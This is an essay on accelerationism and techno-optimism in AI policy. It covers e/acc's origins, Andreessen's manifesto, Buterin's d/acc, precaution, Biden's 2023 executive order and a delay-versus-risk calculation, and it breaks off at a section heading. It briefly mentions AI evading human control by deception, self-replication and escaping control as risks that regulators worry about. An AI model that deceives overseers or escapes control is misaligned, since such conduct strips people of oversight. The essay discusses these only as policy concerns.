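# Accelerationism in AI policy: how techno-optimist arguments reached governments and what they changed

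## Accelerationism, techno-optimism and precaution: the terms and the starting point in 2023

Accelerationism, in AI policy, is the view that governments and companies should deliberately speed up the development of artificial intelligence. It usually rests on techno-optimism, the belief that technology, guided by markets, is the main source of human welfare and solves more problems than it creates. Supporters tend to favour light-touch regulation, which relies on existing law and voluntary measures instead of new binding rules for AI, because they think rules written ahead of any harm do more damage than they prevent. Their opponents want safety-centred policy, under which developers must test powerful systems, disclose facts about them or add safeguards as a condition of building or releasing them. Between 2023 and the end of 2026 the two sides clashed repeatedly over bills, executive orders,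 summits and elections, mostly in the United States but also in Britain and the European Union.

### Where the word comes from

The word "accelerationism" was used in the philosophy of capitalism before it entered the AI debate. In 1972 the French thinkers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked whether the revolutionary course might be to push the market's processes further instead of withdrawing from them. Nick Land, a British philosopher at the University of Warwick, took up this idea in the 1990s with a group of staff and students called the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit. They mixed French theory with cyberpunk novels and jungle music, and imagined capitalism revolutionising itself until artificial intelligence surpassed and eliminated humanity. The group had dissolved by the 2000s. The critic Benjamin Noys popularised the label in 2010, in a book hostile to the ideas it covered. In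 the following years the label was used both for left-wing writers, who hoped to use capitalist technology to get past capitalism, and for Land, who had moved to China and was writing against democracy and equality.

Technology investors picked up the word "accelerationism" from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that treats faster technological and AI progress as a moral goal. Its pseudonymous founders announced it in May 2022. Forbes later identified the most prominent of them, "Beff Jezos", as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with one's resources, many of whose members worry about AI catastrophe. According to Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis (2024), e/acc caught the attention of technology figures including the venture capitalist Marc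 Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator. In October 2023 Andreessen endorsed accelerationism by name in his Techno-Optimist Manifesto. He kept Land's picture of technology and capital as one self-propelling machine but, unlike Land, insisted that the machine serves people.

Far-right extremists also use "accelerationism" to mean a strategy of racial violence intended to hasten the collapse of society and make way for a white ethnostate. AI policy accelerationists share neither the aim nor the method. However, *Trump 2.0 Runs on Tech Accelerationism* (Metcalf, 2025) treats all senses of the word as versions of one strategy, in which people who think their preferred future is inevitable hasten institutional collapse. Metcalf, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, notes that Land influenced the anti-democratic blogger Curtis Yarvin, whom some in Silicon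 Valley read closely. But he also allows that a movement with room for both Land's nihilism and Andreessen's cheerfulness could be called "irredeemably incoherent", and a shared influence is weak evidence of a shared plan. Asparouhova places Land's and Yarvin's readers in a separate faction of the technology world, and she mentions an informal poll in which e/acc followers split about evenly between left and right.

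### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is the rule that a serious possible harm justifies protective action before anyone has proved the harm. Diplomats and lawyers developed it for environmental questions, and its official wordings vary widely in strength.

The best-known version of the precautionary principle in its weak form is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. Under Principle 15, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as ..." to postpone "cost-effective measures". The rule does not require anyone to prove that an activity is safe, and a state can decline a measure that costs too much for the protection it provides.

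The strong form of precaution puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. The *World Charter for Nature*, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1982, ten years before Rio, takes this form in paragraph 11(b). It requires an exhaustive examination before any activity likely to pose a significant risk to nature. Proponents must then "demonstrate that expected benefits outweigh potential damage to nature", and where people do not fully understand the possible harm, "the activities should not proceed". The Charter's requirements vary with the danger. States should avoid activities likely to cause irreversible damage, while projects that may only disturb nature need an assessment and careful planning. The Charter passed by 111 votes to 1, with 18 abstentions, and the United States cast the only vote against (Sands and Galizzi 2012, *UN General Assembly Resolution 37/7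 on a World Charter for Nature*).

Both texts concern the environment, so applying them to AI takes some interpretation. Someone who accepts only the Rio wording can still support a duty to report on dangerous-looking models, even though no such model has yet caused a disaster. Someone who applies the Charter's wording would want developers to show that a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) is safe before they release it. Since nobody can fully predict how a new model will behave once millions of people use it, that rule could come close to a ban. Accelerationists mostly argue as if their opponents held the strong form. Asparouhova's New Atlantis essay presents AI safety advocates simply as followers of the precautionary principle, and e/acc as the opposite conviction that "we will only learn by doing". That is a serious objection to a rule like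 the Charter's, but a much weaker one to a rule like Rio's, which lets people build and learn while governments monitor them.

### Positions between the poles

"Permissionless innovation", a phrase the American policy analyst Adam Thierer popularised in the 2010s, is a position close to the accelerationist end. It is a legal default under which people may experiment with a new technology without asking first, and courts and existing law deal with harms as they appear. Its defenders need not think that AI should go faster, only that nobody should need a licence to experiment with it. Software engineers have long held a similar view, and Asparouhova recalls their campaign against American export controls that treated cryptographic code as a munition. The default works well where society can repair harms afterwards, so its defenders and people who fear extinction disagree largely about whether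 AI's worst harms can be repaired.

People who fear extinction from AI think a sufficiently capable system could escape human control and kill or permanently disempower humanity. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause. In May leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a separate statement from the Center for AI Safety about the "risk of extinction from AI".

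Both accelerationists and AI ethics researchers criticized the pause letter. AI ethics researchers study harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions, surveillance, mistreatment of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies, and those who criticized the letter thought it drew public attention to speculation. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces much of the dispute between ethics researchers and those focused on extinction risk to one factual disagreement. Extinction-focused researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build autonomous agents beyond anyone's control, while ethics researchers put the probability near zero for the foreseeable future. The groups also differ in values. Extinction-focused researchers give priority to the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics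 researchers give priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. Yet both groups want binding rules and support many of the same proposals, which matters for legislation because lawmakers can vote for the same bill for different reasons.

Like accelerationists, AI ethics researchers have accused large AI companies of regulatory capture, meaning that the companies shape the rules that govern them for their own benefit. Both groups argue that talk of extinction makes a company's product look powerful and encourages rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow. Bristow and colleagues list these benefits but leave open whether the risk is real. That seems right, since companies can benefit from such warnings whether or not they are true.

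*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one manifesto from each of the three outlooks: Andreessen's, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warning of extinction, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, a centre of critical work on AI. It concludes that all three groups treat AI's course as largely fixed and so narrow the choices that governments consider. One text per group is limited evidence for that conclusion. The conclusion also fits the critical scholars poorly, since the paper itself describes them as supporters of regulation who influenced the EU's AI Act, and the institute's researchers openly claim the right to refuse harmful systems.

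Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, tried to combine the accelerationists' enthusiasm for technology with serious concern about its dangers. His 10,000-word essay of November 2023 was a reply to Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). Buterin agreed that technology had done immense good and that delay does terrible harm, but he argued that direction matters as well as speed and that the profit motive alone will not lead to a good direction. He called his alternative d/acc, usually read as defensive accelerationism, though he also lets the "d" stand for decentralised, democratic and differential. He wants to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help attackers, without giving more power to a central authority. His examples include open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software and crowd-sourced fact-checking.

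Buterin's *d/acc* (2025), a follow-up written a year later, explains defence, decentralisation and acceleration by describing what happens when each is missing. It argues that without an emphasis on defence, acceleration makes attack easy, which leads either to catastrophe or to someone posing as a protector and staying in power permanently. Without decentralisation, central authorities themselves become a danger; Buterin cites the World Health Organization's slowness to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. Without acceleration, people lose the benefits of growth, and whoever secretly breaks the restraint gets ahead.

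Buterin reports that the most compelling criticism of his 2023 essay came from AI safety advocates. They told him that strong AI might be three years away and superintelligence three more, too soon for defences to mature, so governments must also slow the dangerous work. He conceded that the essay had offered no particular way of doing so. In 2025 he proposed starting with legal liability for users, for the companies that deploy and develop AI, and possibly for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks. If that proved too little, he would support a means of cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. Under one design, industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a weekly authorisation. Few e/acc followers would accept this. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for the career-advice organisation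 80,000 Hours, remarked that the 2023 essay had won praise from two camps then at odds over AI. That may be partly because Buterin had not yet said whether governments should slow AI development.

"Doomer" and "decel" are labels that opponents use for people on the cautious side. Accelerationists call someone a doomer if they expect AI to end in disaster. E/acc followers use "decel", short for decelerationist, for anyone they consider passive and overcautious, including comfortable employees of large technology companies. Neither label describes a real group. The company leaders who signed the extinction statement were building frontier models at the time, many ethics researchers think the extinction scenario is baseless, and advocates of degrowth, who are also called decels, want less economic activity in general. Critics also caricature e/acc as fanatical or cult-like, although one of its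 founders, the pseudonymous Bayeslord, wrote that the movement regards "reliability engineering" on AI as valuable.

### Federal policy at the end of 2023

Congress had enacted no binding safety rules for frontier models by the end of 2023. The United States instead had Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October, two weeks after Andreessen's manifesto appeared and two days before Britain opened the Bletchley summit on AI safety. An executive order is a president's binding instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can cancel it. In the text published in the Federal Register, Biden began with AI's potential for "both promise and peril" and promised to address the risks without unduly reducing the benefits.

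The order's central safety provision was a reporting duty for companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies for national defence, and gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose the duty. The definition covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numerical values a model acquires in training), broad training data, a wide range of uses and high performance at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control by deception. Models met the definition even if they had safeguards against misuse.

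Because nobody can reliably measure such abilities before a model exists, Biden set a stand-in until the Commerce Department could write a better one. The reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters also had to report them if their theoretical capacity reached 10^20 operations per second. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of exactly that capacity would take about eleven and a half days to reach the 10^26 threshold, and real training runs take longer because they are less efficient. A company knows its operation count in advance, but the count measures effort instead of danger. Buterin made a related criticism of a California bill that used training cost as its trigger, pointing to the Chinese model DeepSeek v3, trained for about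 $6 million, and to newer models that shift spending from training to use.

Companies above the threshold had to tell the government about current and planned training, who held the model's weights (its parameters), how they protected the weights from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, had 270 days, until late July 2024, to help write guidelines for these tests. Until then, companies had to report the results of any tests they had done on biological weapons, software exploits, attempts to influence events and self-replication. Read literally, this interim clause required companies to disclose tests but did not require them to run any. Another provision told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign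 customers who trained large models with potential for cyberattacks.

None of this let officials block a training run or a release because of a bad result. Biden's policy was precautionary in the sense of the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, because the government acted before anyone had proved harm but did not require developers to prove safety. Accelerationists could still object that reporting costs money and that thresholds tend to fall over time.

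Their ideas had reached the cabinet by then, but as something to resist. At a defence forum in December 2023 Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce, who was responsible for the reporting duty, warned against the "move fast and break things" attitude that she associated with effective accelerationism, saying that "you can't break things when you are talking about AI". On 20 January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked the order that had imposed the duty, according to the legal database CounselStack. Another order later that month directed White House advisers to review everything that agencies had done under the revoked one (Federal Register, 2025).

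## The arguments of the e/acc notes and the Techno-Optimist Manifesto

Most of what accelerationists argue in policy disputes goes back to two short texts. In July 2022 Guillaume Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, and Bayeslord, who is still anonymous, published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a page of bullet points that starts from physics and ends with free markets. Fifteen months later Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, reached similar conclusions from economics. He put both pseudonyms at the top of his list of "patron saints", but his case does not depend on their physics. Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), published four months before the manifesto, gives a fuller account of his views on China and on the people who call for regulation.

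### From thermodynamics to free markets

Verdon and Bayeslord begin with free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work. A living thing takes in free energy as food or sunlight, uses it to maintain and copy itself, and gives off heat, which increases the entropy (roughly, the disorder) of its surroundings. The American physicist Jeremy England has suggested that this helps explain how life began. In his theory of dissipative adaptation, matter with a steady supply of energy tends towards arrangements that absorb and dissipate that energy well, even before anything can reproduce. The theory builds on equations by Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks, which imply that a process becomes exponentially less likely to run backwards as it gives off more heat. Verdon and Bayeslord conclude that "the universe exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and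 turns it into more entropy. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Verdon describes life as a sort of fire that seeks out free energy and grows.

The argument then extends from molecules to economies. Things that copy themselves use up free energy faster, so evolution is a special case of the same tendency. Intelligence is a quicker version of evolution, because an intelligent animal can find new resources within its own lifetime. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" made of many people that compete for resources as organisms do. Capitalism directs resources to the organisations that are useful to the rest of civilisation, so Verdon and Bayeslord count it as a form of intelligence too. They conclude that people should help this process along.

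Verdon and Bayeslord argue against regulation using the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher's theorem that natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster when fitness varies more within it. If half the firms in an industry grow by 1 per cent a year and half by 3 per cent, average growth starts at 2 per cent and rises as the faster firms come to make up more of the industry. If every firm grew by 2 per cent, selection could not raise the average. Verdon and Bayeslord therefore want as much variety as possible in technologies, companies and laws, and they object that regulators make everyone do the same thing.

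Selection works this way only if other firms survive when one fails. In a 2026 interview on the podcast Manifold, the host, physicist Steve Hsu, told Verdon that he expected safety advocates to welcome as much variety as possible, provided they could reduce the risk of outcomes that go very badly for humans. Verdon replied that this is impossible because breakthroughs come from the same unpredictable extremes as the bad outcomes. He is right that nobody can reliably pick winning technologies in advance. But selection cannot continue after a failure that destroys the whole population, so the argument from variety assumes that AI will not fail in that way.

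The physics is also shakier than the notes suggest. The Jarzynski and Crooks equations compare a process with its own reversal. To say that one future is likelier than a different future, one also has to know how easily matter can reach each of them. England's best-known result concerns a population whose members copy themselves at rate g and fall back into their ingredients at rate δ. He derived a limit on growth:

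g ≤ δ · e^Δs

Here Δs is the total entropy that each act of copying produces, in units of Boltzmann's constant. For copying to happen a million times as often as its reversal, each copy must produce at least ln(1,000,000), or about 14 units. According to *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019), a review of the field, higher dissipation allows a higher maximum growth rate, while greater durability and organisation lower it. The result therefore sets only an upper limit on growth, and a system that burns more energy need not grow faster.

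Physicists dispute even the upper limit. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, points out that replicators do not decay back into what they were made from. A dead bacterium breaks down into waste, not into the sugar it ate. Copying and decay are therefore separate processes, and no universal law connects their rates. *Origins of Life* (2017), a review of the physics of life's beginnings, reverses cause and effect, calling dissipation "a consequence of selection of information, not a driver of it". Things that carry instructions for copying themselves quickly will spread, and their energy use rises as they do. England's own group offered *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014) as only "the beginnings of a physical account of adaptation". Verdon and Bayeslord, not England's group, extended the theory to corporations and AI.

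### Whether what the universe favours is good

Even if the physics were sound, it would only predict what tends to happen. Verdon and Bayeslord move from that prediction to what people should do by writing that e/acc follows the "will of the universe". A reader's comment under the notes mocks this with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills her death, and who explains that her body will nourish younger living things. Decay is as natural as growth, so the fact that something tends to happen is no reason to help it happen. Philosophers usually trace this objection to David Hume, who observed in the eighteenth century that writers move from "is" to "ought" without explaining how.

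The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald drew a different rule from similar physics. In 1912 he proposed a "thermodynamic imperative", quoted in *The Beginning and the End* (2013): "Waste not free energy; treasure it and make the best use of it." Ostwald wanted people to be thrifty with energy, whereas Verdon wants them to capture and use ever more of it. Like the e/acc notes, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) leaps from physics to what people should do. It warns of the danger that computation will overload the biosphere, yet it rejects slowing down on the ground that growth is among the "physical imperatives of the universe".

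Verdon replied on Manifold that he does have a theory of value, and that physics supplies a better measure of it than the usual one. He sees his rivals as effective altruists who want to maximise pleasure and minimise suffering. In his view, pain is only a noisy signal that a creature or its genes may not survive, and a society that chased pleasure for its own sake would end up with slot machines and addictive video feeds. He would rather measure survival directly, by how much free energy a civilisation captures and uses to sustain itself and grow. The Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they command, is roughly such a measure. He compares people who find this inhuman to those who berated Galileo for moving the Earth from the centre of the universe. He also warns that whoever stops adapting will die out, and sums this up as "accelerate or die".

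This answers the charge that e/acc has no values, and pleasure does have the defects he describes. But Verdon has still chosen to value persistence, and someone could accept the physics and care more about happy people than about captured energy. Capturing more energy also doesn't always help a civilisation persist. One that captures a great deal of energy for a century and then destroys itself has persisted less well than one that captures little but lasts ten thousand years, so anyone who values persistence above everything has a strong reason to be careful with technologies that might end civilisation. "Accelerate or die" is a claim about competition between groups, and the laws of thermodynamics don't determine whether it is true.

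Hsu also asked about people who would reject any future without humans, however advanced. Verdon said he understood the feeling but wanted a morality that does not depend on whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. He expects some people to merge with machines, some to alter their genes and some machines to go their own way. Andreessen, who insists that technology and capital serve people, does not share this view.

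### Technology as the only lasting source of growth

Andreessen writes that economies grow in only three ways: through more people, more use of natural resources, or better technology. He argues that technology is the only lasting source of growth, because rich countries are losing population and natural resources are limited. He also holds that "everything good is downstream of growth", so in his view slowing technology would deprive people of nearly everything they value. He puts AI first because it adds to the supply of intelligence, which produces all other technology.

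Economists accept much of this. In 1957 Robert Solow attributed about seven-eighths of the rise in American output per hour of work between 1909 and 1949 to technical change, and the rest to extra capital. Andreessen is wrong that the world's population "may already be shrinking", since the United Nations expects it to grow into the 2080s, but his argument doesn't depend on that claim.

Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus for the claim that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create, which makes innovation "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". The figure matches Nordhaus's 2004 estimate that American innovators outside farming captured about 2.2 per cent of the gains from technological advance between 1948 and 2001, counting only profits above a normal return on investment. That estimate is an average over half a century, and it covers how people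 divided the gains but not harm to outsiders, such as pollution or climate change, the subject of the work for which Nordhaus won his Nobel prize. The estimate also supports public funding for research, though Andreessen does not draw that conclusion from it. The standard argument is that markets produce too little innovation when innovators keep so little of the value.

Some critics reject the premise that growth is good. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that economic activity is closely tied to energy and material use, that extra income does little for wellbeing once people have met their needs, and that AI companies competing for profit and speed will neglect safety. They doubt that greater efficiency will protect the environment, because a factory that saves resources usually produces more. Andreessen argues that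 technology repairs the environmental damage it causes, and notes that American carbon emissions per person are lower than they were a century ago. That is true, but he is wrong to add "even without nuclear power", which supplies nearly a fifth of American electricity. The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found no income level above which satisfaction stops rising, although each extra dollar matters less.

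A more troublesome objection for Andreessen accepts his premises. Technology may be the source of lasting growth even if some technologies are not worth having as fast as possible. People got richer from chemistry while governments banned particular chemicals. O'Neill and colleagues report that forecasts of AI's effect on the world economy run from almost nothing, through a few per cent over a decade, to explosive growth or human extinction. An accelerationist can fairly reply that if explosive growth is possible, even a short delay would forgo a great deal of growth. But if AI is that powerful, a serious mistake would also do great harm, and the growth argument provides no way to compare that harm with the loss from delay.

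### Knowledge that regulators lack

The case against regulators comes from Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian-born economist who argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people, who each know something about their own work and wants. He argued that prices combine this knowledge without anyone having to understand it all, and that central planning fails because planners have no substitute for prices. Andreessen repeats the argument against planners and extends its spirit to regulators, reasoning that officials are further from the facts than the people who build and buy AI, so their rules will do worse than the market. Verdon and Bayeslord add that an economy is a chaotic system and that officials work from crude models of it. They think even total surveillance would fail, because officials would have to reduce everything they saw to ideas a human can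 understand. They also argue that a single centre of control is easy to corrupt.

Hayek himself accepted some regulation. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he wrote that a state could ban certain poisons, or require special precautions in their use, without harming competition. He distinguished such rules from telling a factory what to make. Prices reflect what buyers want and what production costs, but not harm to people outside the sale. AI developers also know how their models performed in tests of dangerous capabilities, while their customers do not. A law requiring developers to publish those results would add to the knowledge available in the market.

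Defenders of Hayek's knowledge argument can reply that officials still have to write their rules before they know what matters. Biden's order, for example, used a count of arithmetic operations as a stand-in for danger. Andreessen would rely on existing laws, since hacking, theft and building biological weapons are crimes whatever tools the criminal uses, and he proposes that governments ban new bad uses as people identify them. He also wants governments and companies to use AI vigorously for defence, much as Buterin later did. Relying on laws against misuse, like permissionless innovation in general, suits fraud better than harm that no court can put right, and it depends on the police finding the culprit. The knowledge argument is therefore a good reason to stop officials from approving designs or listing permitted uses, but a poor reason to oppose tests and disclosure.

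### Precaution and nuclear power

Nuclear power is Andreessen's main example of the harm caution can do. He argues that reactors would have replaced fossil fuels, but excessive caution stopped them and caused great suffering. In the manifesto he calls the failure to build them "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". He argues that caution about AI will do similar harm, and he calls preventable deaths caused by delaying AI a form of murder.

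The data on deaths support him. The Oxford-based publication Our World in Data estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly from air pollution, and nuclear power about 0.03, including the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths since 1971 by displacing fossil fuels. When Germany closed reactors after Fukushima, power companies burned more coal and gas, and the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha attributed about 1,100 additional deaths a year to the switch.

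Andreessen's history is less accurate. He writes that people invented the precautionary principle to prevent the spread of civilian nuclear power, but legal historians usually trace it to West German clean-air policy in the early 1970s. American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Demand for electricity had slowed after the 1973 oil shock, interest rates were high, and projects were running far over budget. Safety rules caused part of the overruns. In 2020, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues traced more than half of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as supervising labour, and they attributed only some of the rise in the cost of containment buildings to regulation. France did build most of its reactors within about fifteen years, but a state-owned utility built them under a government plan,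 which is evidence against the view that central planning always fails.

Nuclear power's low death toll also comes from one of the most strictly licensed industries in the world. Operators build containment domes and rehearse emergencies partly because regulators require it, so the death toll doesn't show that unregulated reactors would have been as safe. Engineers also know roughly how bad a reactor accident can be and can check their estimates against decades of operating records, which don't exist for frontier AI.

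Supporters of nuclear power answer the point about licensing well when they ask whether the last and most expensive rules were worth having. American regulators require operators to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", a standard with no fixed stopping point. As they tightened the rules, coal plants went on killing people every year. A regulator who had counted those deaths would have stopped sooner. AI regulators can learn from this to count the harm from delay as well as the harm from haste, which the Rio Declaration already allows by calling for cost-effective measures. But the nuclear case does not show that governments should let companies build first and look for safeguards afterwards.

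### Rules that protect large firms

The economist Bruce Yandle coined the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983, after noticing that American laws against selling alcohol had two kinds of supporter. Baptists supported them out of conviction, and illegal sellers supported them because they removed competition. Andreessen applies the idea to AI. The Baptists sincerely fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation formed "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" and shut out start-ups and open-source developers. He expects the bootleggers to win because they are cynical and the Baptists are naive. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was a current example. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman said he opposed regulatory capture while recommending licences for AI systems above a certain capability.

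The argument is that the cost of complying with rules falls hardest on small firms, that large firms have more influence over how officials write them, and that safety rules will therefore strengthen the large firms. Andreessen cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to make banks safer, and the biggest banks' growth after it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because several of those banks had bought failing rivals during the 2008 crisis, before the act existed. A better example is the European Union's privacy regulation, which took effect in 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by about 15 per cent in the following week, and that the remaining market became more concentrated, with Google gaining relative to smaller firms even though the officials who wrote the law had not set out to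 help it.

Legislators can reduce the problem by designing rules that burden the largest firms and spare their competitors, for example by setting a threshold as high as the one in Biden's order. Accelerationists can answer that large firms have the staff to shape the technical standards behind such thresholds. Their argument is strongest against licences, which let officials decide who may enter a market, and weakest against duties that fall only on the biggest developers.

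Andreessen counts AI safety researchers among the bootleggers because they are paid to worry about AI. In notes on a copy of Andreessen's essay, the critic Alan Jacobs replied that Andreessen himself earns more the more AI succeeds, since his firm invests in it. Andreessen concedes that pointing to motives is not enough and that his opponents' arguments deserve an answer on the merits.

Verdon's version of the argument is more about political power than market share. He told Manifold that he worries about a merger between governments and AI laboratories. He called Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a good person, but said that anyone who concentrates so much power attracts people who want to seize it, and that one central body is easier to corrupt than many. He wants open-source AI to spread the power. People who distrust markets can share this worry, and it is a much stronger argument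 against a single state-backed AI project than against safety tests for several competing companies.

### The race with China

Andreessen calls a Chinese victory "the single greatest risk of AI". He argues that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a tool for controlling its population and intends to export it through telecoms networks, foreign loans and consumer apps. He warns that if the United States and its allies hold back, China will take the lead and be able to spread this system of control. He therefore wants the West to develop AI as fast as it can, under the slogan "We win, they lose", which he takes from Ronald Reagan's strategy towards the Soviet Union.

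Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows a close race between the United States and China. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 compared the two countries' best models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers. The American lead fell from about 9 per cent in January 2024 to under 2 per cent in February 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute, used a wider set of tests and estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. With a lead that short, a long pause by the United States alone would probably let China move ahead. But the gap narrowed while the United States had no binding federal safety rules for frontier models, so American regulation did not cause the narrowing.

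China, like the West, regulates AI. Since August 2023, it has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering many generative AI services to the public. An accelerationist may reply that these rules mainly restrict political content and hardly restrain research on more capable models. That is largely right, but it means a government can review products before release and still have a competitive industry.

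Safety advocates' main objection is that a country gains nothing by being first to build a system nobody can control. They can also accept the race and ask how to use the lead. A 30-day review before release would use up about a seventh of a seven-month lead. If the company keeps training its next model during the review, it loses that month only once, not with every release. The best accelerationist reply is that AI increasingly helps build better AI, so a small lead could become a large one. This would make each month more valuable, but it would also leave less time to notice a dangerous model before it helped build its successor.

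Accelerationists disagree about what winning means. Andreessen wants American and Western AI to reach "absolute global dominance", yet he also wants no barriers to open-source AI, which Chinese companies can download too. Verdon told Manifold that the greatest danger is a large gap in AI power between companies or countries, because the stronger could dominate the weaker, and he wants capabilities spread as evenly as possible. Disputes over chip exports in 2025 raised the same choice between keeping a lead and spreading the technology. Andreessen's plan for beating China also calls on the "full power" of governments, which is hard to reconcile with his view that central authorities know too little to direct an economy.

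### Which arguments need the ideology

Readers have readily accepted parts of the manifesto without accepting all of it. James Pethokoukis, a pro-market economics writer, said in his introduction to *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism* that he had yet to find a word in the manifesto he disagreed with. Stephen Downes, a Canadian specialist in online learning who was willing to call himself a techno-optimist, sympathised until he reached the passages on markets and capitalism.

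None of the five arguments depends on thermodynamics. A free-market economist who had never heard of e/acc could accept most of the reasoning about growth, dispersed knowledge and regulatory capture. George Stigler, of the University of Chicago, argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation for their own benefit. The argument from nuclear power is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The China argument is more a strategist's than an economist's, and it appeals both to people who want the state to direct industry and to people who do not.

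The manifesto's absolute claims depend on its ideology. Andreessen believes that more technology can solve every material problem, that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and that people should drive intelligence and energy "to infinity". In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) uses the first claim as the model of an excessive trust in technology, which leads people to simplify social problems and neglect other remedies. He coded 14 texts that AI executives published between 2017 and 2025 and found a broad range of views, which became more polarised after the launch of ChatGPT. Andreessen is therefore a poor guide to the whole industry's views, although Pérez-Urbina's scores rest on his own reading and he presents them only as rough indicators.

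An economist who opposes a safety rule can change sides if the rule turns out to cost little and prevent great harm, but those findings give no reason to reconsider to someone who thinks every delay is wrong. In a fight over a single bill, though, the two often vote the same way and use the same arguments, so it can be hard to tell them apart.

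## Weighing the cost of delay against the risk of catastrophe

Andreessen calls delaying AI a form of murder because he believes people will die whom AI could have saved. He names car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war among the causes of death that AI can fix. By the same reasoning, if officials who slow AI are responsible for the people who die waiting for it, then companies that hurry are responsible for any extra chance that AI kills everyone. Both camps can at least use the same calculation, which weighs deaths from delay against the added risk of catastrophe.

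### The sum for one year's delay

Let N be the world's population, D the number of people who die each year, f the share of those deaths that earlier AI would have prevented, and q the fall in the probability of human extinction that a year's delay brings. Delaying AI by a year pushes all its later benefits back by a year, so it eventually costs f × D lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by q saves q × N lives on average, in the way that a safer road saves lives although nobody can name the people it saved. Counting only people now alive, delay is worth it when

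q × N > f × D

According to INED's *All countries*, a table of United Nations projections from the French demographic institute, the world has 8.3 billion people (N) in 2026 and 7.7 deaths a year for every 1,000 of them. That makes about 64 million deaths a year (D), close to the 63 million for 2025 in Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), *How many people die and how many are born each year?* Dividing D by N gives 0.77 per cent, so q has to exceed 0.77 percentage points times f.

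If AI would have prevented every death (f = 1), delaying it by a year leads to 64 million deaths. To be worthwhile, the delay must lower the chance of extinction by more than 0.77 percentage points, for example from 5 per cent to below 4.23. If AI would have prevented a tenth of deaths (f = 0.1), the delay leads to 6.4 million deaths and the threshold is 0.077 points, or about one chance in 1,300. Road crashes, the first of Andreessen's examples, kill about 1.2 million people a year, so an AI that ended all of them would have an f of about 0.02 and a threshold near one in 7,000. For a 90-day delay, the period at issue in a 2026 dispute, each threshold is about a quarter as large.

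A delay cannot remove more risk than exists, so someone who puts the risk of extinction at half a per cent should oppose a year's delay if f, the share of deaths that AI would prevent, is 1. If f is 0.1, the same person should accept the delay if it removes about a sixth of the risk. Accelerationists who regard extinction as fantasy can reject delay without claiming much for AI medicine, because if delay removes no risk, even a small medical benefit is reason enough to oppose it.

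### Life-years and future people

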